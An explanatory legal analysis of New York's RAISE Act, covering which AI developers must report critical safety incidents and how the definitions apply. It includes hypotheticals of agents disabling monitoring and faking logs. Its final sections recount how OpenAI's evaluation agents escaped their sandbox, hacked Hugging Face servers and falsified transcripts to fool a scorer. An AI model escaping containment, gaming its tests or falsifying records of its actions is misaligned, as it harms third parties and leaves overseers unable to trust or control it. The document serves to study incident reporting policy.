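# New York's RAISE Act: reporting AI safety incidents and the penalties for not reporting them

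## What the RAISE Act is and whom it covers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a state law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. From 1 January 2027, companies that train such models must report their most serious failures, which the Act calls "critical safety incidents", to the state within 72 hours, so no report is due yet. The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The biggest developers must also register with DIGIT, help fund it, and publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. The contents page of the New York State Senate's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* (2026) lists the law as sections 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law.

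Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. The first is someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), resulting in death or injury. The second is a developer losing control of a model, again resulting in death or injury. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

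Developers can see safety incidents that outsiders can't, which is the case for requiring them to report. A company that trains a large model holds the weights, logs and test results, and it may use the model internally before anyone outside has access. Regulators, customers and academics see little beyond the released product. If a model disables a monitoring tool on the company's own servers, the company may be the only one able to notice. Legislators made a similar argument in their findings, which the New York State Senate prints at the head of the final text. They wrote that timely reports let the government monitor effectively if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. They added that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer gives information consistent and sufficient enough to protect people.

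The party best able to see a failure also has the most to lose from reporting it, and the state has few ways of its own to check.

### From the 2025 bill to the registration portal

The legislature passed the first version, the 2025 bill, in June of that year. It went well beyond reporting. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained that developers would have had to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and could not have deployed a model that would create such a risk. The bill also had a wider trigger (the legal test that decides whether an event must be reported) and fines ten times as high. It covered companies based on what their computing had cost, not on their income.

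Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that the legislature pass a second, agreed bill rewriting the first, which in New York is called a chapter amendment. Lawyers who advise AI companies relied on this promise. Two weeks after the signing, *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) analysed the version that legislators had promised to pass, not the one they had enacted.

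Hochul gave her reason in a memorandum issued with her signature. She wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. She may have had in mind provisions like the ban on "unreasonable" risk, since a company can hardly know in advance whether it has met such a standard.

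New York's negotiators took the compute threshold, the revenue threshold and most of the wording on frameworks and transparency reports from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. This fairly clearly helps developers subject to both states' laws, as the law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Federal politics also favored alignment. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The White House regularly complains that such laws form a patchwork of conflicting rules, which is harder to say of a statute that mostly repeats California's. Whether this influenced Hochul is a guess, since the reason she gave was specificity. New York still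 kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's, added a registration requirement and gave DIGIT the power to make rules.

The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives the rest of the timetable. Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment repeals the 2025 bill, replaces it with a new Article 44-B and sets the start date as 1 January 2027.

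That text provides only for "an office" within DFS, and in the spring Davis Polk described the office as still unnamed. By September the office had a name and its first full-time employee. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported for the newspaper Newsday that Marc Gilman would join as deputy director and oversee the rollout of the Act. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. His hiring was announced on 21 September, a little over three months before the first report could be due. By then there had been several cases in which developers' AI agents escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies.

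DIGIT, which receives the incident reports, opened its registration portal on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Hochul launched a $55 million research centre the same day at the state university in Binghamton, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Her office can sue developers under the Act, including for failing to report incidents.

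### The compute line

The RAISE Act's scope depends on how it defines "frontier model". Section 1420, set out in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that its developer trained on broad data and designed for general output, and that users can adapt to many different tasks. A system built only to predict the shapes of proteins would presumably fall outside the definition, however much computing its training used.

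During training, a language model reads text in fragments called tokens and predicts what comes next. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) to make its predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. It is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model trained on better data may be more capable. But a developer can calculate it before training starts, which nobody can do for the model's capabilities.

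A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for every parameter and every token. About two of the six go into making the prediction (one multiplication, one addition), and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. Take a model with 400 billion parameters, or 4 × 10^11, and 40 trillion tokens of training text, or 4 × 10^13:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

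That is 4% below the threshold, so the model is not a frontier model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the calculation includes only the active parameters.

After the main training run, developers usually put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a good score. Section 1420 counts this computation too, along with fine-tuning and any other material modification by the developer. If the reinforcement learning takes another 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the same model becomes a frontier model. The model was only 4 × 10^24 operations short of the threshold. At the same number of operations per token, that is about 1.7 trillion more tokens, a small addition to the original 40 trillion. A company can therefore cross the threshold without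 starting a new model, so it has to keep a running count of operations.

The Act does not say how to count the computing used to train a model. It is unclear, for example, whether the computing one model uses to write training text for another belongs in the second model's total. Reinforcement learning also involves generating many attempted answers. The natural reading of "computing for" reinforcement learning includes the computing used to generate them, but a developer close to the threshold would have a motive to read it otherwise. Developers do not have to publish their totals, so outsiders who want to check them will have to estimate.

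A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. The definition counts computing that the developer "intends to use", so a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a run planned to be large enough. The model itself seems to qualify only later, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The reporting duty covers incidents involving a developer's frontier models, so if something goes badly wrong when the run has reached 6 × 10^25 operations, a literal reader could argue that there is no frontier model yet and nothing to report. It is hard to believe that the drafters wanted this, but the question matters because only the developer can observe a model during training.

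The last term is "large frontier developer," which means a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. This includes revenue unrelated to AI.

### Three firms

A hypothetical laboratory with $12 billion in revenue and several models above the compute threshold, all on sale in New York, is a large frontier developer. A hypothetical start-up that has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and took in $80 million last year is a frontier developer but not a large one. Their duties under sections 1421, 1422 and 1428 compare as follows.

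| Duty | Laboratory, $12 billion in revenue | Start-up, $80 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only (release date, intended uses, restrictions and the like) |
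| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes, and none about compliance with its own framework | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | Yes | No |
| Send DIGIT summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Yes | No |
| Register with DIGIT and pay a share of its costs | Yes | No |

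The 72-hour deadline in the first row applies to smaller developers too, because section 1422 places it on "a frontier developer", with no revenue test. Press accounts often get this wrong. Spangler and Chip Dispatch both present the deadline as a duty of large developers, while EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes it correctly. A start-up does not face the attorney general's fine, which section 1427 reserves for large developers.

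The start-up's status can also change even if its models don't. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Affiliates' revenues are counted together, so if a bigger company takes control of it, the start-up may become a large frontier developer immediately. An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. Section 1420 sets no percentage at which a shareholding amounts to control, so a start-up with one very rich minority investor would want to check whether that investor counts as an affiliate.

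The third firm is an insurer with $3 billion in revenue. It downloads a model with freely available weights, which the original maker trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses another 10^22 operations to fine-tune it on old claims files. Davis Wright Tremaine says companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other people's models fall outside the definition of a frontier developer, but it does not list fine-tuning, so the insurer's status is less clear.

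Section 1420 can be read in two ways. It counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards a model's total computing. If the original run counts no matter who carried it out, the insurer has trained a model whose total exceeds 10^26, and is a frontier developer. Its revenue would also make it a large frontier developer, with every duty in the laboratory's column, although it contributed about one part in 20,000 of the computing.

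The other reading starts from the definition of a frontier developer, which is a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The insurer has used 10^22 operations, which is far too few. The counting rule also refers to modifications that "the developer applies", which suggests that a company counts only its own work.

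This second reading seems better, if only because the first would cover many ordinary businesses that nobody thinks of as AI developers. But the second reading would leave some models with no frontier developer. If the maker of the earlier model sold it at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the buyer added the 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the finished model would have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, but neither company would have used that many. Nobody would then have to report to DIGIT when the model failed.

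The law firms Morrison Foerster and Davis Polk both restate the counting rule in their guides without saying whose modifications it includes. The original maker must report incidents pertaining to "its" frontier models, but the definitions leave open whether those include a copy that a stranger has downloaded and retrained. Even if they do, the maker may never hear of the copy's failure. DIGIT could clarify both points, since section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the Act.

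### The New York connection, and who is exempt

Section 1425 limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A chatbot that New Yorkers can sign up for is surely deployed there, wherever its servers are. Most commercial models will easily meet this test.

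The Act requires the model, not the incident, to have a connection to New York. If a model on sale in New York helps to cause a disaster in Texas, the developer must still report to DIGIT. But if a developer sells other models in New York and keeps its newest one for its own staff, developing and running it entirely in California, a failure involving that model appears to fall outside the Act. One engineer working with it from a Manhattan office might change that, because the Act covers models "operating in part" in New York, a loose phrase that section 1420 does not define. Davis Wright Tremaine summarised the scope more narrowly, as developers who make their models available in New York. That summary omits models developed or operating in the state, the two connections that matter for unreleased models.

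The legislators plainly meant the Act to reach internal models. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and every incident report must include whether the incident was associated with internal use. However, a developer that builds and runs its models outside New York can withhold some of the most informative failures from DIGIT, at least until it puts the model on sale there.

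Section 1426 makes two exceptions. The first is for accredited colleges and universities in New York State, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It does not cover a university in Massachusetts, and a New York university that sold access to a frontier model would probably lose the exemption for that part of its work. The second is for the Empire AI consortium and its institute. Empire AI provides shared computing for research at New York's public and private universities; the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) describes its newest machine as a $40 million supercomputer. The state has therefore exempted its own project from the duty to report. This exception has no research condition, so it would apply even if the consortium trained a frontier model and lost control of it.

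### Registration, the fee and the public list

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with DIGIT and has paid its share of the office's costs. Registration gives DIGIT a name, an address and a telephone contact, but the section gives it no power to turn a company down, so the requirement is not quite a licence.

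The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to include every name under which the company does business, its principal address, the address of each office in New York, and a first, second and third contact for inquiries from the state. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and most listed companies have none. DIGIT can ask for further information on the form, and might ask for the compute figures that developers need not publish. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the facts change materially.

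Large frontier developers together pay for DIGIT. DFS charges them "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the Act, direct and indirect. Section 1428 does not specify how to calculate the shares. They could be equal, or depend on revenue or the number of models, and with so few companies paying, the choice makes a real difference to each bill. If DIGIT cost a hypothetical $10 million a year and five companies registered, equal shares would be $2 million each. The arrangement spares the state budget, but it also means that the companies DIGIT oversees pay for any staff it hires. DFS charges banks and insurers for their supervision in much the same way.

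The deadline for registering is 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. A company that misses it risks a daily penalty, though a state spokesperson would not give details when reporters asked what action might follow. The state has not said which companies must register. Chip Dispatch named OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a safe inference from their size, but the Act does not name any companies. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on a small blog two days after the portal opened, reported that the portal was behind a login and that the state's announcement named no registrants.

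That should change, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, leaving out only their contact details. Anyone will be able to see which companies accept that the Act covers them, and a rival or a journalist will be able to point out any that are missing. The list will not include smaller frontier developers, such as the start-up with $80 million in revenue, because they must report incidents but do not register. DIGIT will therefore start work in January without a complete list of the companies that must report to it.

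## Deciding whether an event is a critical safety incident

The simplest way to apply section 1420 to a problem with a frontier model is to start with the harm. If anyone died or was injured, the developer can check whether the cause was a breach of the model's weights or a loss of control over the model. If more than 50 people were harmed or the damage exceeded $1 billion, it can check whether the model contributed in one of three listed ways. If nobody was harmed, it can check whether the model deceived its own developer. Section 1422 requires a report once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, even without proof.

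### One injury is enough

A breach of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident if someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. The intruder could be an outsider, an employee or, on a natural reading, the model itself. One victim is enough, and the injury probably need not be serious. The text published by the New York State Senate uses only "bodily injury" here, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk requires "serious injury" and the Act's 24-hour rule requires "serious physical injury". The Act doesn't define any of these phrases, but bodily injury should include a broken wrist and not a drained bank account.

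The harder element is causation. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in March, strips out the safety training and uses the model in September to attack a hospital's network. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies on the way. The developer has nothing to report under this heading until that death. Even then, it has something to report only if it learns whose model the attackers used, and if a death at the end of such a long chain "results" from the theft. The developer may well never learn that the model was its own, and even if it does, its report would come at least six months after the theft, too late to help the hospital.

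A loss of control also requires only one death or bodily injury. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools. If an agent running warehouse robots keeps operating them after a command to stop, and a robot breaks a worker's arm, the incident looks reportable. If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose and a patient falls ill, the injury may be worse, but nobody has lost control of the model. The wrong answer is an ordinary malfunction, which section 1420 does not cover.

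Between these cases, the answer depends on what "loss of control" means, which the Act does not define. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on preparing for such events, uses a strict definition from the 2026 AI Safety Report, under which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The warehouse agent does not meet that standard, because a manager could have cut the power. The strict definition suits a paper about catastrophes but fits section 1420 poorly, because legislators concerned only with models that nobody could bring back under control would probably have set the harm threshold higher than one injury. A looser reading, that the model acted outside its operators' limits and they failed to stop it in time, seems closer to what the legislators meant. It is also closer to the federal government's term "control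 incident".

The loss-of-control clause also doesn't specify whose control matters, whereas the deception clause refers to the developer's controls and the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading its "developer or user". If the warehouse company can't stop the agent but the developer could shut off its access at any moment, it is unclear whether control has been lost, though a cautious developer would assume it has.

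The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal proposal, notes that experts don't agree on how to evaluate loss of control. It compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still has no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. DIGIT could prevent some of this uncertainty in New York by defining the terms in its rules.

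Property damage doesn't count under either of these headings. If the warehouse agent wrecks $20 million of stock but doesn't injure the worker, the developer has no loss-of-control incident to report. The chart *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) includes "loss of property" in the loss-of-control clause, but those words aren't in the enacted text.

### Harm on a catastrophic scale

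Property damage counts only when it is enormous. The Act requires developers to report any "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so a developer has to check the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a minimum scale of harm and lists the kinds of conduct covered.

Deaths and serious injuries presumably count together, so an event with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries passes the 50-person threshold. But the definition doesn't combine casualties with financial damage, so an event with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither the 50-person threshold nor the $1 billion one.

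All of the harm must arise from "a single incident", and it may be hard to tell where one incident ends. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that no existing definition settles, along with how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. Suppose an unsupervised agent breaks into 6,000 companies over two weeks and costs each of them $200,000. The total of $1.2 billion passes the threshold if the break-ins count as one incident, but not if each is counted separately.

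Section 1423 adds that a fall in the value of equity is not property damage. If a cyberattack costs a listed company $300 million to repair and takes $5 billion off its market value, only the $300 million counts. Without this rule, a fall in the share price could make a modest incident count as a catastrophe. Other intangible property does count, so stolen trade secrets could bring an event over the damage threshold, although a developer would struggle to value them within 72 hours.

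The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Surprisingly, this list seems to exclude some very destructive cyberattacks. For example, a skilled hacker might direct a model step by step through an attack that destroys $2 billion of property. The model would be under human supervision throughout, do what its user wanted, and not help build any of the listed types of weapon. The attack seems to fall outside the definition unless a court decided that a model has "evaded" its developer when it ignores its safety training at a hacker's request. The Act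 doesn't define "cyberattack" either, but a definition wouldn't change the result in this example.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that recites a published paper on a toxin therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the definition. The exclusion probably doesn't apply if the model spends a week helping someone fix errors in their production process, because no paper contains that help. It also doesn't apply just because a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use, but not the activity of state or foreign governments. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute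 to the harm. It seems to add little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

The exclusions limit only what counts as a catastrophic risk. They do not relieve a developer of its duty to report if a federal agency lawfully uses its model, loses control of it and injures one person.

The word "materialization" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, and three people die. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, this kind of incident requires the full 50 victims or $1 billion. That is the more natural reading, since a risk of mass death materializes when there is mass death. But one could also argue that a catastrophic danger did come about, and that the three deaths are "harm resulting from" it. A developer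 in this position would be foolish to rely on the first reading and not report the incident.

### Deception that harms nobody

If nobody has been harmed, an event is reportable only if it meets the deception clause, a point Sidhu and colleagues made about California's identical wording. The clause has five elements, all of which must be met: the model used deceptive techniques, it used them against its developer, it did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and the way it happened demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

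Suppose an engineer at a laboratory asks a coding agent to speed up an internal program. The agent switches off the tool that records its commands, then writes fake entries into the log so that the tool still appears to be running.

The invented entries are fairly good evidence of deception. If the agent had switched off the tool because it was slowing the program down, and had accurately recorded doing so, it would have defeated the monitoring without deceiving anyone. Many real cases will fall between these two. Arnold and Llerena observe that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions, and that an agent which breaks its restrictions may simply be using every available means to finish its task. The words "to subvert" add to the difficulty because they appear to require a purpose. Engineers can look for a purpose in the agent's written reasoning, or run the task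 again without the monitoring tool and see whether the false entries still appear, but neither method is conclusive. DIGIT could reduce the difficulty with a rule that any false record which hides a model's actions from its monitors counts as a deceptive technique, whatever the model's purpose.

The clause covers only deception of the developer. If the same agent worked for a bank and falsified the bank's logs, the clause would not apply unless the developer relied on those logs for its own monitoring. This limit matters because most agents work for customers, and a customer who finds false logs may be the first to see a model behaving deceptively.

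The exception for evaluations covers tests in which developers deliberately give a model a chance to deceive them. Requiring a report each time the model did so would make little sense, and might lead developers to run fewer of these tests. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the public broadcaster KQED, read the same wording more broadly, as excluding the safety evaluation from which OpenAI's agents broke out in the summer of 2026. But that evaluation tested hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena think it arguable that the exception does not apply, because OpenAI did not design the evaluation to elicit deception. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception is for an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". On that reading, the exception would not cover a model that faked its logs during a chemistry test, since the test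 was not designed to elicit deception.

During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes gets a high score by tampering with whatever measures its performance. The exception for evaluations does not apply, because a training run is not an evaluation. Whether the developer must report the tampering then depends on the final element.

The Act sets no baseline for that element, "materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose the laboratory had estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance that its model would contribute to a catastrophe within a year, and revised this to 1 in 10,000 after finding the false logs. The risk is ten times higher, which sounds material, but it has risen by only 0.009 percentage points, which may not. The Act doesn't specify which comparison to use, and few developers could defend either estimate. The verb "demonstrate" is more helpful. The agent was probably no more dangerous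 on the day it faked the logs than on the day before, but the event may demonstrate that it was more dangerous than anyone had thought, and that appears to be enough.

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. They note that an agent that can act skilfully on its own does more damage when it misbehaves, but that almost any improvement in a model's abilities has the same effect. A developer that preferred not to report could usually find an honest-sounding argument that one set of false logs is very unlikely to lead to 50 deaths.

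### What the 2025 bill would have caught

Under the 2025 bill the developer would have faced a different test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) made a "safety incident" reportable in two situations. One was a known case of "critical harm". The other was any of four kinds of event, if it occurred in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

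- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request;
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative control;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

None of the four kinds of incident required an injury. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), summed up the test as something going wrong with a company's safety precautions in a way that makes the company more worried about risk. The risk had to be "increased" but not "materially increased", and nobody had to decide whether a model had meant to deceive.

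Critical harm was in some ways narrower than today's catastrophic risk. It meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill did not list evasion of control separately.

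The bill also counted harm inflicted by another person as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist might therefore not have known that critical harm had occurred until it concluded that it could have prevented the attack. Most lawyers would be reluctant to admit that to the attorney general. The current Act requires only a material contribution, a change that Gluck also notes.

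Five invented events show how far the two tests differ.

| Event | RAISE Act | The 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | Not reportable | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm, as it probably does |
| A warehouse agent ignores a stop command and breaks one worker's arm | Reportable, if this is a "loss of control" | Reportable only if it shows an increased risk of critical harm |
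| A coding agent falsifies its developer's logs in ordinary use | Reportable if it meant to subvert monitoring and the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable if the event shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| An unsupervised agent openly destroys $400 million of a bank's records | Not reportable | Probably reportable, as autonomous behaviour that shows an increased risk |
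| A terrorist kills 60 people with a chemical weapon that a model gave expert help in making | Reportable | Too few victims for critical harm, but probably reportable as unauthorised use |

Only in the case of the broken arm may the RAISE Act require more than the 2025 bill, which would have let a developer leave an isolated injury unreported if it had no bearing on larger dangers. The Act requires less in other cases, and the difference is greatest for stolen weights. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely, but the developer doesn't have to tell DIGIT about the theft until someone is hurt.

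### Was it right to narrow the trigger?

Some of the 2025 bill's language was very loose. Agents constantly do things that no user requested, such as installing software they need for a task. If a laboratory's agents ran a million tasks a day, and one in 50,000 included an unrequested action that looked slightly worrying, the laboratory would have 20 possible reports to consider every day. Its lawyers might send them all to avoid a fine for missing one. A new office like DIGIT could easily overlook a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. California officials made a similar argument about their own statute, which has the same definition as New York's. A spokesperson told the news site Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

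The other argument was certainty, in line with Governor Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked specificity. It is usually easy to establish whether someone has died. Having one definition for California, New York and Illinois also has some value, because a developer's staff can learn a single test.

Arnold and Llerena reply that if a law requires reports only after deaths or massive damage, the government will learn little from them that it would not already know. They also find the deception clause circular. Someone has to investigate an event to decide whether it involved deception and showed an increased risk, but a report is meant to give the government the information it needs to find that out. They would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report, and would add events that are unexpected or reveal a failure of safety or security.

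Mowshowitz pointed out that the report required by the 2025 bill could be two sentences long: someone gained unauthorised access to our model on Tuesday, and this makes us more worried about it happening again. Writing such a report seems unlikely to distract a company from dealing with the break-in. The greater burden is deciding which events qualify, and a test as loose as "other than at the request of a user" would have required companies to do this often.

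The arguments for narrowing the trigger are therefore good for stray agent behaviour and unauthorised use, which happen often and mean little in most cases. They are much weaker for stolen weights. Thefts of frontier models should be rare enough that reports of them would not overwhelm anyone, and requiring an injury makes the rule less certain, because a company can confirm a theft far more easily than it can confirm that a distant death resulted. A bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies New York's four kinds of incident but drops the injury requirement for breaches of the weights and for loss of control. The choice is less clear for loss of control. Without the injury requirement, the duty to report would depend entirely on that undefined phrase, and a developer would need to know whether an agent that ignored one command for ten seconds was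 out of control.

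## The definition tested on the AI incidents of 2026

Between May and August 2026, AI agents run by two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into another company's servers, took over part of their own developer's research network, filed visa applications with the United States government and sent a false lead to detectives in a murder case. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so neither company had to report these incidents to New York. If it had been, Anthropic would almost certainly not have had to report the visa applications or the murder tip. OpenAI would have had to report the hacking only if it counted as deception, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

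### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sealed computing environments, with some safeguards switched off so that the test would show the models' full abilities. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These seem to have caused much of the trouble, since they made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

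Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and a way onto the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, rather than to steal the answers.

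Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to some of its computing clusters, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. They also broke into a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a user's account at another company that OpenAI's technical report does not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

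OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI shut the service down, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

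Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, and the public on 21 July. KQED noted that a spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

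The Act covers only frontier models with some connection to New York, so a report would have been required only if at least one of the two models in the attack qualified. Both are very likely above the compute threshold. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, presumably to New Yorkers among others. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that only a small number of OpenAI's staff used. If none of those people worked in New York and the servers were elsewhere, the research model may fall outside the Act. The case for a report would then depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private data.

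Assuming the Act applied, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out. OpenAI's account of the break-in includes no theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them. OpenAI did lose control of the agents in any ordinary sense, since they spent days doing things that nobody at the company had requested or knew about, but there is no sign that anyone died or was injured. The agents' conduct also fits the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The only missing element is scale, since repairing several clusters of servers and replacing stolen credentials does not cost $1 billion.

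### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so any duty to report it would have to come from the deception clause. The best evidence of deception is what the agents did to the records of their own work.

Early on, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They expected the scorer to also read the transcript of each run (the log of everything the agent did) and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so they researched how to edit, delete or fake their transcripts. Some made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. If that rate held across all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 90 contained false entries.

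Faking a log is deceptive on almost any definition, but it is less clear whether the agents did it against OpenAI, to subvert its "controls or monitoring". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a scorer is neither, because it measures how well a model hacks and does not restrain it, so the agents only cheated on a test. The state could reply that OpenAI uses the results of these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a false score may lead to weaker safeguards later. It could add that a human investigator would read the same transcripts, so an agent that fakes them to fool the scorer will fool the investigator too.

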